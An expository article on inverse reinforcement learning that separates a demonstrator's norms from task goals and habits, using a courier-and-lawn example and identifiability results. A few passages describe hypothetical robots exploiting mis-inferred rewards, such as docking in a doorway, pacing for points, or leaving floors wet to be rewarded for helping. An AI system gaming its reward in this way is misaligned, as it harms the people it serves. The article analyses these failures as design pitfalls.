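# Separating norms from task goals in behaviour learned from demonstrations

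## What is mixed together when a person shows how to do a task?

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a group of methods in robotics and machine learning for teaching a machine a task by showing it how someone does it. A person drives a car or steers a robot arm, sensors record what happens, and an algorithm works out from the record how the machine should act. Engineers use these methods because nobody can program an action for every situation a robot will meet. Writing down a score for the robot to maximise is also hard because, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robot can get a high score in ways its designers never wanted.

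A record of a demonstration contains more than the task. Gammelli and colleagues list "what should we learn to imitate?" among the first questions a designer must settle, since much of what an expert does has no bearing on the job. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) mentions errors and differences of style between operators. But some of the extra behaviour is worth learning. A waiter who carries a tray across a crowded room also follows rules about how close to pass to strangers and who gives way, and a robot waiter should follow them too. The same waiter may also, out of habit, walk around the spot where a table stood until the restaurant removed it last year. The problem of separating norms from task goals is whether an observer with a good description of the task can recover the rules the person followed without also picking up the person's habits.

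### A courier and a lawn

A courier delivering parcels to a house can cross the lawn, which takes one minute, or walk round it on a paved path, which takes three. If each route's score is the negative of its time in minutes, the lawn scores −1 and the path −3. Over many deliveries, she takes the path 90% of the time.

If she cared only about a short walk, she would usually cross the lawn. There are three obvious explanations for why she doesn't. She may be following a norm against walking on other people's lawns. She may have a habit of going round, left over from an earlier time. Or the observer may have misunderstood the task, perhaps because the ground is soft and crossing it would slow her down by five minutes. A log of her movements could look the same in all three cases.

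### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is everything in the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the courier stands and whether she still has the parcel. An *action* is something she can do in that state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so her policy at the garden gate gives 90% to the path and 10% to the lawn. A *reward* is a number that scores an action in a state. A *discount factor*, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so with a factor of 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9³, or about 73%, of its full value. Together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, these make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions.

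A *demonstration* is a record of the states a person passed through and the actions they took while doing a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for a policy that maximises it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead starts from demonstrations and infers the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) report that the largest published application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16 to 24%. For recommending routes, it hardly matters why people avoid a street. The data look the same whether someone avoids it because it is ugly or because the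 residents object to through traffic.

People also do different things on different days, and an observer needs some model of that. The usual one is the *softmax demonstrator*, who takes better actions more often:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, b) / σ), where the sum runs over every action b available in state s

π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the value of that action, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted reward the person can expect afterwards. The number σ sets the amount of noise. When σ is close to zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random.

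If each delivery is a single choice, the value of a route is just its reward. With σ set to 1, if the courier cared only about walking time, the lawn would have a weight of exp(−1) = 0.37 and the path a weight of exp(−3) = 0.05, so she would take the path on about 12% of deliveries. The observer has to explain why she takes it on 90%.

The noise can be interpreted in more than one way. In economics, Rawat and Rust explain, the person is assumed to always pick the best option, and the choices look random only because the observer can't see some of the reasons. For example, the courier may cross the lawn on one delivery in ten because her van is double-parked. The IRL literature more often derives the formula by assuming that the person prefers mixing actions for its own sake, which Rawat and Rust find hard to motivate on economic grounds. An early Bayesian version of IRL treats departures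 from the best option as mistakes. All three give the same formula for a single choice like the courier's, but the difference matters once norms are involved, because crossing the lawn could be a lapse from the norm or an exception that everybody on the street would accept.

### Adding the parts together

The idea of splitting the reward in two comes from work on how an agent could act for the same person across many tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe someone who gets coffee, drives to work and deals with colleagues during a working day. Each task has its own goal, but the person has the same concerns in all of them, including health, money, and moral and legal principles. So in each task the person maximises the sum of a known task reward and an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks. Their other example is parking, where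 it is easy to reward a self-driving car for ending up parallel to the kerb, but a car with only that reward may box in the cars next to it.

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, make the same split for a household robot. They argue that the task part is the easier one to write, since a camera can check whether the floor is clean or the rubbish is out. The rest, which they call the common-sense reward, covers far more cases, such as handling fragile things carefully, not wasting electricity and closing cupboard doors.

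With norms as the object of interest, the natural name for the second part is the *normative reward*, the part that scores compliance with norms in any task. The additive model is then:

total reward = task weight × task reward + normative reward

The *task weight* measures how strongly the demonstrator cares about the task relative to the norms and the noise. Both papers in effect set it to one, but people in a hurry have a higher task weight, so it is better to keep it as an explicit parameter. The noise level σ can be fixed at 1, because dividing σ and every reward by the same number leaves every probability unchanged.

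The courier takes the path nine times as often as the lawn, so she must value it more by ln 9, or about 2.2. Walking time lowers the path's value by 2 relative to the lawn. With a task weight of one, a norm that accounts for her behaviour must therefore lower the value of crossing the lawn by 2.2 + 2 = 4.2.

Habit enters differently, since a habit is a pull on action and need not reflect anything the person wants. The usual model gives the person a *default policy*, the probabilities they fall back on without deliberating, and multiplies it in:

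probability of an action ∝ default probability × exp(total reward)

Suppose the courier has no norm, but has a default of taking the path 98.5% of the time. The shorter route reduces that to 90%. The formula also gives 90% with neither a norm nor a default if soft ground makes crossing take 5.2 minutes instead of the 1 minute the observer recorded.

An observer who subtracts the assumed task reward from the inferred total is left with a *residual reward*, here a penalty of 4.2 on the lawn. The residual equals the normative reward only if it contains nothing else, which the observer cannot determine even with unlimited data from a single task. Besides habits and missed costs, it can include concerns that are stable across tasks but are not norms. For example, the fixed part of the reward in Amin and colleagues' model includes the person's health and finances, and a courier who dislikes wet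 shoes will dislike them in every task.

### Norms, customs and habits

In *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of her book *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms by what a person's choice depends on. People carry umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbours do. She calls such a pattern a *custom*, which individuals prefer to follow unconditionally "because it meets their needs". An action that meets a need gets repeated until it becomes a habit, and when many people have the same need, the habit becomes a custom. Everyone may know that everyone else follows the custom, but they don't follow it for that reason.

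A *social norm* is a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe both that most of the people who matter to them in the situation follow it (an empirical expectation) and that most of those people think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). If only the first condition matters, as with fashions in shoes, Bicchieri calls the rule a descriptive norm. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her earlier book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), adds that the person must know the rule exists and applies to this type of situation. It also allows that some people comply only when there is a prospect of sanctions, while for others the expectation itself is enough.

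The courier is following a norm only if she knows there is a rule about lawns, believes that other couriers mostly keep to it, and believes that they or the residents think she should. If she stopped believing these things, she would start to cross the lawns, whereas a courier who took the path out of habit would keep taking it.

"Preference" here means a disposition to choose, which need not involve liking. Bicchieri gives the example of someone who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it, and so prefers vanilla. This definition fits IRL fairly well, because an inferred reward also summarises choices and need not match what anyone enjoys. The courier may think the concern about lawns is silly and still have a normative reward of −4.2 for crossing one.

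The additive model fits Bicchieri's account less well in other places. It gives each action in each state a fixed number, whereas on her account the number should depend on what the courier believes about other people. A normative reward therefore describes a norm only while the expectations behind it hold. Her account of social norms also leaves out strictly moral rules, which a person would follow even if nobody else did. A courier who avoids trampling gardens because he thinks it is wrong, whatever others do, is not following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, yet an engineer would presumably want a robot to learn that restraint too. It seems reasonable to let the normative reward cover both kinds of rule, although only social norms depend on beliefs about other people.

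A habit here means a tendency to repeat an action in a familiar situation, whether or not the action still serves a goal or a norm. This meaning is slightly broader than in Bicchieri's examples, where the repeated action still does some good.

These differences may not be visible to an observer. Bicchieri remarks in *The Rules We Live By* that a purely behavioural definition of norms could not distinguish shared standards of fairness from everyone's habit of brushing their teeth in the morning. Looking for signs of thought doesn't help either, because people often follow norms automatically. She groups norms with habits as default rules that a familiar setting triggers without deliberation. Prohibitions are the hardest case, because complying with one means not doing something. An observer who sees no footprints on the grass cannot tell from that alone whether a rule kept people off it.

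Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Norms in the Wild* suggests that one practice can be a custom for some members of a group and a social norm for others. An engineer who pools the records of twenty couriers may therefore be averaging over both. The tests that can separate norm from habit all need something beyond a log of what people did, such as a change in what they believe about others.

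### Why an engineer wants the parts separate

For an engineer who wants a delivery robot and has the courier's records, the simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, which fits a policy directly to the recorded states and actions. This method is known to work poorly in situations the records don't cover. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. A cloned policy may copy the expert's right turn at a particular junction, but it is no help at a junction the expert never visited, where a robot that has learned to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can still plan a route. Small errors also add up, because each one takes the robot further from the situations in the records. A policy can match the recorded actions closely and still fail when it runs, which is why *Physical AI* recommends testing on complete tasks.

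The standard argument for learning a reward is Ng and Russell's view, quoted in Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018), that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But the engineer's tasks will change, and a single inferred reward for delivering parcels combines the delivery goal with the lawn norm. To reuse it for another job, the engineer has to replace the task reward and keep whatever belongs to the norms.

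Suppose the parcels are now urgent medicines and every minute matters three times as much, so the task weight rises from one to three. If the norm explanation is right, crossing now totals −3 − 4.2 = −7.2 and the path −9, so the courier would cross on about 86% of deliveries, and most residents would probably forgive her. If the real cause is soft ground that slows her down, crossing totals about −15.6 and she would almost never do it. A cloned policy that has no input for urgency would still take the path nine times in ten.

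Changing the task weight does not separate the norm from the habit in this model, since a default of 98.5% also leads to 86%. The engineer still needs to know which it is, because the robot should keep a norm and drop a habit.

*Misattribution* means assigning behaviour to the wrong source, and for norms it can go wrong in two directions.

The first mistake is to copy a habit as if it were a norm. Say the courier began to walk round the lawn when the owner kept a bad-tempered dog. The dog died years ago, the owner has since laid stepping stones, and the other couriers cross every day without anyone minding. The engineer's software finds the residual penalty of 4.2 and classifies it as a norm. At every house in town, the robot will then walk up to four extra minutes to avoid crossing the grass, even though nobody wants it to.

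The other mistake is to discard a norm. This time the residents do want people to keep off the grass, and the couriers know it and expect it of each other. The engineer assumes that couriers want short walks and treats their detours as noise in an attempt to cross the lawn. The robot crosses every lawn, and within a week the turf is rutted and residents have complained to the company. An engineer can also discard the norm by treating the detours as deliberate but attributing them to the task. For example, an engineer who thinks the couriers are avoiding soft ground will see no reason for a robot with wide tyres to go round.

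## What does one task reveal when its reward is known?

Assume for now that the courier's recorded walking times are right and that habit plays no part. The residual of 4.2 found earlier, or 4.197 more exactly, assumes a task weight of one. It is the log-odds of her choice, ln 9 = 2.197, plus the 2 by which the task reward favours the lawn. If she cares only half as much about time, the residual is 2.197 + 1 = 3.197. In general:

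residual in favour of the path = 2.197 + 2 × task weight

Every task weight fits her deliveries equally well. Another thousand deliveries would make the estimate of 2.197 more precise but would not help to choose the weight.

A courier with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 0.5 and a residual of 3.197 behave identically on ordinary days. The choice between them matters for the urgent medicines, when every minute counts three times as much. The first courier then keeps to the path on only 14% of deliveries, and the second on 55%.

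The ambiguity is about units. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) fixes the noise at 1, which is harmless for the total reward. But an engineer who writes the task reward in minutes adds a second unit, and the task weight is the exchange rate between minutes and noise. We can't infer that rate from a choice between two routes if a norm may apply to one of them, but a third route could reveal it. Suppose there is also a paved side path that takes four minutes, and no norm favours either path. The courier would take the shorter path 2.7 times as often as the longer one if the task weight is 1, and 1.6 times as often if it is 0.5. We can also determine the weight by watching her do other tasks.

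A second gap is that the log-odds give only a difference, so the 4.197 could be a penalty on the lawn, a bonus for the path, or some of each. Suppose the company installs a parcel locker at the gate that takes two minutes to use and isn't covered by any rule. With a task weight of one, a courier who feels a penalty on the lawn would use the locker for 71% of deliveries. A courier who feels a bonus for the path would use it for about 4%. Calling the residual a penalty on the lawn therefore assumes that norms neither favour nor discourage walking on a paved path. That assumption is easy to accept for a garden path, but in a longer task the observer needs a similar one in every state.

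### Economists had the same problem

Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. For example, they try to infer a bus company's costs from its decisions to replace engines. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that their model is the same as the standard version of IRL.

The two differ only in how they explain the noise. In the economists' version, the reasons that the observer can't see add a random extra to the value of each action. If the extras are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), averaging over them gives the softmax formula. It also gives the value of being in a state before the extras are known:

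V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over every action b available in state s

In the IRL version, the preference for mixing actions takes the form of a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the person spreads their choices. Maximising the reward plus this bonus leads to the same softmax formula and the same V. In both versions the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

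where r is the total reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the states that might come next. The equations match exactly when the extras have mean zero and unit scale and the entropy bonus has a weight of one. The two versions then give every possible record of states and actions the same probability, so no quantity of demonstrations can show which is true.

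The economists' theorems about what behaviour reveals can therefore be used for norms without changes. V is a kind of soft maximum. It is never lower than the value of the best action, and exceeds that value by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. At the garden gate, where the path has a value of −3 and the lawn has a value of −5.197, V is −2.895.

### All the rewards that fit

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the expression for Q and rearranging gives the reward:

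r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

With unlimited demonstrations, an observer can learn the policy π and the probabilities of moving between states. If the observer also knows the discount factor, V is the only unknown left on the right-hand side, and one might hope that the behaviour is consistent with only one V.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that an observer can choose any function V, compute r from the formula, and get a reward for which π is the right policy and V the right value function. Their proof uses the gap in each state between the true value function for r and the chosen V. The equations make each state's gap a kind of average of the gaps in the states that can follow it, multiplied by the discount factor γ. The largest gap is therefore at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. By the same reasoning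 the smallest gap cannot be negative, so every gap is zero.

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent constraints, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one. In a building with 100 locations and four possible moves at each, the observer has 300 constraints on 400 rewards, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom.

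Now suppose the observer also knows the task reward and subtracts it:

normative reward = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − task weight × task reward(s, a)

This assumes the residual contains only norms. For a given task weight, the subtraction shifts every candidate by the same amount and rules none of them out. V therefore still has 100 free numbers even when the task reward is known perfectly, and the task weight is an additional unknown.

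The simplest candidate sets V to zero everywhere, so the reward is just ln π. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly. For the courier, it gives −0.105 for the path and −2.303 for the lawn. Subtracting the task rewards of −3 and −1 leaves +2.895 for the path and −1.303 for the lawn. The difference is still 4.197, but an engineer who took these values literally would conclude that couriers earn moral credit for using a path.

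Setting V to zero does more harm in longer tasks, because ln π depends on everything that follows from an action. Suppose two corridors each take a minute to walk, but corridor A ends at a lift with a queue that adds three minutes at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a task weight of one, the queue lowers the value of corridor A by 2.7, so a courier with no norms would take corridor B about 94% of the time. The two corridors have the same immediate task reward, so subtracting it leaves this difference in place, and the engineer infers a "norm" of 2.7 against corridor A. The robot would still avoid that corridor after the company installed a faster lift.

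This mistake is easy to make with real software. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator, which amounts to treating V as constant. Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Deep PQR* that maximum-entropy IRL, a popular family of methods, tends to treat Q as the reward, so facts about the environment end up in the inferred reward. For someone looking for norms, those facts include all the task's future penalties.

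### A potential of ten on a doorway

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simple example of the ambiguity. An agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

The general version, *potential shaping*, comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. It assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward. The extra term raises the reward for entering a state with a high potential and lowers it for leaving one. This has the same effect on the formula for r as replacing V with V − Φ, so behaviour stays the same. Conversely, if two rewards lead to the same softmax policy in the same environment with the same discount factor, they can differ only by a term of this form. Kang traces this converse to 2002 work by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar and to Cao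 and colleagues.

Suppose a doorway has a potential of 10, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Stepping into the doorway gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and stepping out gives a penalty of 10. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the moment of entry, and the two cancel. Waiting in the doorway doesn't change the total, because each step there adds a penalty of 1, which equals the gain from delaying the penalty of 10 by a step.

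No demonstration in this building can therefore show whether the potential is present, but the potential changes what an engineer sees in the residual. With a potential of 10, people seem to approve of stepping into doorways, while with a potential of −10, stepping in carries a penalty of 9, which looks like a rule against blocking the way. Many offices have such a rule, but these demonstrations contain no evidence for it.

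The potential starts to affect behaviour when the environment lets the agent stop at the doorway. Suppose a new building has a charging dock there, and the robot's shift ends when it docks. Nobody in the demonstrations docked, so the learned reward includes no penalty for docking. The robot gains 9 for stepping into the doorway and never loses the 10 for stepping out. If the 9 is large compared with the rest of its reward, the robot will end its shifts docked in the doorway, blocking people's way.

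A different discount factor also breaks the cancellation. With a factor of 0.8, each pass through the doorway earns the robot 9 − 8 = 1 point, so it could collect points by walking back and forth. With 0.99, each pass loses the robot 0.9 points, so it will take detours to avoid doors.

Two results on how dangerous this is can seem to conflict because they concern different ways of writing the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, whereas Rawat and Rust warn that behaviour does change when the transition probabilities do. In the 1999 version, the agent gets the bonus when it arrives in a state. An inferred reward usually scores an action in a state, averaged over where that action led in the old building. If stepping forward from a certain spot in the hall used to lead into the doorway, the reward for stepping forward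 there is still 9 after the builders have moved the door.

An engineer can use ln π in place of the reward without determining the potential. van der Laan and colleagues prove that this gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. It also correctly predicts what the person would do if someone took away one of their options.

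The same reasoning covers a change of task. Suppose the engineer knows the task weight, removes the old task reward and adds a new one. Every candidate changes by the same amount, so the candidates still differ only by a potential and still predict the same behaviour. The 100 free numbers therefore don't matter for a new job in the same building, and the engineer can reuse the norms without knowing exactly what they are. But new jobs often end in new places, as with the charging dock, and changing where a job ends changes the environment.

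### Fixing one action in every state

One number is free in each state, so the observer needs one extra fact about each state. Economists usually treat the reward of one action there as known. Geng and colleagues call this action the *anchor action*. Magnac and Thesmar proved that knowing its reward in each state is enough to recover the whole reward when the observer also knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

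For norms, the natural version of the assumption is that one action in each state, the anchor action, has a normative reward of zero. Knowing the task reward helps here because the anchor action's total reward, g(s), is then the task weight times its task reward. Economists often set g(s) to zero, but the method of Geng and colleagues works for any known g(s).

Kang gives the proof in three steps, which need only a small change to allow for g(s):

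1. The log-odds between any action and the anchor action give the difference between their values. If the observer can find the value of the anchor, the other values follow.
2. For the anchor action, the formula for r becomes V(s) = g(s) − ln π(anchor | s) + γ E[V(s′)], where the average is over the states that can follow the anchor. V is the only unknown. If the observer starts from any guess and applies the equation repeatedly, the error shrinks by at least a factor of γ each time, so there is only one solution.
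3. With V known, the formula for r gives the total reward of every other action. Subtracting the weighted task reward leaves the normative reward.

If the path is the anchor at the garden gate and the task weight is one, then V = −3 − ln 0.9 = −2.895, with no future value to add because the delivery ends after this choice. The total reward for the lawn is ln 0.1 − 2.895 = −5.197. Subtracting its task reward of −1 leaves a normative reward of −4.197. In the doorway, the anchor could be waiting, whose normative reward is then assumed to be zero. Only a potential of zero satisfies this assumption. A potential of 10, for example, would give waiting a normative reward of −1.

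The anchor does not determine the task weight. With a weight of 0.5, the same three steps give −3.197 for the lawn, so the engineer gets one normative reward for each possible weight.

van der Laan and colleagues prove a more general result. The observer doesn't need to know the reward of any single action, as long as there is some known policy whose average reward is known in every state. Rawat and Rust describe the case where that average is zero. An anchor action is then simply a policy that always picks the same action in a given state. Another common choice is the policy that picks all actions equally often, which forces the rewards in each state to add up to zero. This is convenient, but it is a poor description of norms. Applied to the courier's normative reward, it would give −2.1 for the lawn and +2.1 for the path, and the moral credit for using paths would be back.

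It may be better to collect the missing fact directly. van der Laan and colleagues suggest using a second dataset of observed rewards for actions drawn from the known policy. For norms, an engineer could show residents a random sample of actions in each kind of situation, ask how acceptable they are, and use the average rating. The engineer would still have to convert the residents' scale into the units of the reward, which is the task-weight problem again.

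Even a correct anchor can work badly with limited data, because the second step uses the logarithm of how often people choose it. Suppose couriers stop and wait at the gate once in a thousand visits on average. If the observer sees them do it twice in a thousand visits, the estimate of V at the gate shifts by 0.7, and so do the estimated rewards of all the other actions there. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens to such errors when someone uses the reward in a new environment. Errors pass directly into the plan if the reward is estimated first and then used for planning. They show that solving both stages together removes most of this effect when the errors are small, and a test in a simulator of sepsis treatment supports the comparison. Their method still needs the engineer to choose an anchor first, and it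 can't correct for a wrong one.

### Is doing nothing neutral?

Kang describes the anchor assumption as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about behaviour in the original environment, where any anchor fits the data equally well. But an engineer who moves a robot to a new building relies on the anchor being true, because a false one can give wrong predictions there even if the model fit the original data perfectly.

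The anchor is usually the action of doing nothing. Geng and colleagues justify this choice with the example of firms, which typically earn nothing from a market they don't enter. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction, in which the anchor was to stop reading. Both examples are convincing because the payoff is money or enjoyment that people get only by taking part.

Doing nothing is most plausible as an anchor, or zero point, when the norms are prohibitions, because people comply with a prohibition by not doing something. A courier who stands at the gate isn't walking on the grass, opening anyone's post or pushing past a neighbour, and the task reward already accounts for the time she loses.

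But some norms require people to act, so a person can break them by standing still, for example when a visitor has fallen over or an ambulance needs to get past. In a busy doorway, standing still is itself the offence.

Suppose a visitor has fallen in a corridor, and the true normative reward is −5 for doing nothing and 0 for helping. An observer who assumes that doing nothing is neutral will set its reward to 0 and infer +5 for helping. The difference between the two rewards is correct, so a robot that finds someone on the floor will make the right choice. But the robot now gains 5 points each time it helps, when helping should only avoid a loss. This error is harmless in the original building because it is a potential, so the inferred reward also contains a penalty for entering a corridor where someone has fallen, which offsets the gain. The penalty may not apply in a new building where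 people fall in other places. Without it, a cleaning robot would have an incentive to leave the floor wet, because it would gain reward by helping people who slipped.

The anchor can be a different action in each state, which helps somewhat. The engineer could use waiting at the gate, walking on the path in the garden, and helping in the corridor. But to choose helping as the anchor, the engineer must already know that people ought to help, which is the sort of thing the demonstrations were supposed to teach. The method therefore needs some prior knowledge of the norms, though one acceptable action per situation is much less than a full set and is probably easy to name for most situations. The difficult situations are those where the engineer doesn't realise that a duty exists.

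A method can also do without an anchor if it assumes something about the form of the reward. One well-known method assumes that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. Kang shows that this method can recover such a reward only if actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected, and the training converges exactly. A reward of this form can express a norm against being on the lawn. But many norms are about how people do things, such as knocking before they open a door, and the reward can express these only if the state records what the person has just done. Shehab and colleagues instead look for rewards that change rarely over time, or that combine only a few features. A similar preference for a short list of rules seems sensible for norms, although the simplest list that fits the behaviour need not be the one people follow.

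### Actions that people never take

All of this assumes that the observer knows the probability of every action in every state. Real demonstrations leave gaps, and strong norms make them larger. If every courier respects a "no entry" sign, the records contain no examples of how couriers behave beyond it. Cao and colleagues note that the reward cannot be identified in a state the demonstrator cannot reach, and in practice the same is true of a state the demonstrator never visits.

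Even within the states people visit, the record may only give a lower limit on the strength of a norm. Suppose the penalty for crossing the lawn is 10 and the task weight is one. The courier then crosses about once in 3,000 deliveries, and a log of 500 deliveries has an 85% chance of showing no crossings. An observer with such a log can be fairly confident that she crosses on less than 0.6% of deliveries, which implies a penalty of at least 7.1. The penalty could just as well be 10 or 50, and the difference would matter for a robot deciding whether to cross a lawn in an emergency.

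More demonstrations help only with what the task can reveal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. But their measure of error counts each combination of weights by how much it affects behaviour, so the guarantee doesn't cover combinations that never affect it.

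A perfectly optimal demonstrator is the extreme case. If the courier always takes the best action, and always takes the path, the observer learns only that the path is at least as good as the lawn. With a task weight of one, the lawn penalty must then be at least 2. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that such demonstrations give a set of inequalities that many rewards satisfy. One of them is a reward of zero for everything, since it makes every action optimal. If the task reward is known, a total reward of zero would mean that the norms exactly cancel the task. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour beat the alternatives by the largest margin. Applied to the lawn, that rule would raise the penalty to the maximum the engineer allowed.

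So we can infer the strength of a norm only from how often people break it, and the estimate depends on the noise we assume. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive and explain that it is appealing mainly because it makes the computation much easier. The assumption matters most for the norms that people break least often. If the noise were normally distributed with the same spread, the inferred difference in value for a courier who crosses on 10% of deliveries would be 2.3, close to the log-odds of 2.2. For a courier who crosses once in 3,000 deliveries, the difference would fall from 8 to about 6.2, and the inferred penalty from 10 to 8.2.

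## What does watching the same person in other tasks add?

The courier's ordinary deliveries fit any task weight, but her urgent ones can show which weight is right. Suppose every minute costs twice as much when a parcel is urgent, so the task reward falls to −2 for the lawn and −6 for the path. If the norm stays the same, the log-odds of taking the path become:

(2.197 + 2 × task weight) − 4 × task weight = 2.197 − 2 × task weight

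She would take the path on 55% of urgent deliveries if her task weight were 1, and on 77% if it were 0.5. Observing a hundred urgent deliveries would be enough to estimate the weight to within about 0.2.

The observer can find the norm without accurate walking times. On ordinary days, the log-odds of taking the path equal the pull of the norm minus the pull of the task, and on urgent days the pull of the task doubles. Doubling the ordinary log-odds and subtracting the urgent ones therefore leaves only the norm, which is 2 × 2.197 − 0.197 = 4.197 if she takes the path on 55% of urgent deliveries. If she detoured only because of soft ground, doubling every cost would double the log-odds, so she would take the path on 99% of urgent deliveries and the same calculation would give zero. A change of stakes can therefore separate a norm from a missed cost, but not from a habit.

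The weak point is the assumption that the norm stays the same. Residents may be more forgiving when a parcel is urgent, and the courier may know it. Suppose the true penalty is 4.2 on ordinary days but 3.2 on urgent ones. She then takes the path on only 31% of urgent deliveries. Because the observer assumes a constant penalty, they infer a task weight of 1.5 and a penalty of 5.2, which is higher than the true penalty on either kind of day.

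### Designing tasks to find the norm

Amin and colleagues used their two-part reward to build a theory of such comparisons, which they call *repeated inverse reinforcement learning*. A new task can change the task reward, the starting point and where actions lead. They assume the person always acts optimally, without noise.

If a courier's choices had no noise, so that she always took the best route, we would not need to estimate her task weight separately. With a weight of 1 and a penalty of 4.2, she would switch to crossing the lawn once a minute counted for more than 2.1 times its usual amount. With a weight of 0.5 and a penalty of 3.2, she would switch at 3.2 times. The switching point gives the penalty in minutes (4.2 in the first case and 6.4 in the second), which is all a robot needs to weigh crossing the lawn against saving time.

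Amin and colleagues call two normative rewards equivalent if they lead to the same best policies in every possible task. They prove that this happens only when the two differ by a constant, meaning the same number added in every state. A constant clearly changes nothing, because every policy's total goes up by the same amount. (This relies on tasks that never end. If a robot could finish early, a positive constant would reward it for dawdling.)

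For the other direction, suppose two candidates differ only in the penalty for being on the lawn, which is 0.4 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and the task reward exactly cancels the second candidate everywhere. The person starts on the lawn and can either stay there for good or step onto the path for good. Under the second candidate, the total reward is zero everywhere, so both choices are equally good. Under the first, the total reward is −0.3 per step on the lawn and zero on the path, so they leave. A suitable task can expose any other difference in the same way.

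When the learner can choose the tasks, it can use the same trick to find the normative reward quickly. One state is a reference point, with a normative reward of zero. In every other state, the person can stay for good or move to the reference state for good, and the learner sets a task reward for staying. Suppose normative rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the lawn's is −0.42. The learner first sets the task reward to 0, and the person leaves, so the lawn's normative reward is at most 0. At 0.5 the person stays, so it is at least −0.5. At 0.25 they leave, so it is between −0.5 and −0.25. Each demonstration halves the range, so finding the reward to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) demonstrations. Finding it to within 0.01 takes seven, however many states there are, because the learner searches all of them at once.

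The count of seven demonstrations understates how much data the learner would need in practice. Each demonstration in this theorem shows what the person would do from every starting state, so in a building with 100 locations it stands for at least 99 separate runs. The tasks, such as standing on a lawn forever for a fee, are also unlike most real jobs. And a real person would not switch cleanly at the threshold, so the learner would have to repeat the offers close to it.

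The learner can also leave the task reward at zero and change only the environment, as Amin and Singh (2016) showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They separate ambiguity that comes only from how the reward is written, such as an added constant, from ambiguity that further experiments can remove. They also show that when the learner has a limited set of environments to choose from, picking the most informative one each time does nearly as well as the best possible selection for a fixed number of experiments.

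### Learning from mistakes

A household robot has to do whatever jobs it is given. For this case, Amin and colleagues let an opponent choose the tasks, so that their guarantee covers the worst possible sequence. The robot proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's average reward per step is more than ε below that of the best policy, it counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what they would have done.

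The robot keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every normative reward not yet ruled out, and acts as if the reward at its centre were the true one. When the robot makes a mistake, the person's policy is better than the robot's under the true reward, but no better under the reward at the centre. The true reward must therefore lie on one side of a cut through the centre. The robot discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

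With d unknown numbers, each cut shrinks the volume by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))). The cuts always leave a small region around the true reward, so they must eventually stop. The number of mistakes is at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε), which is of order d² log(d/ε). For a building with 11 locations, one of them the reference, d is 10, and with a tolerance ε of 0.1 the limit is about 1,065 mistakes. With 100 locations and the same tolerance, it is about 119,000.

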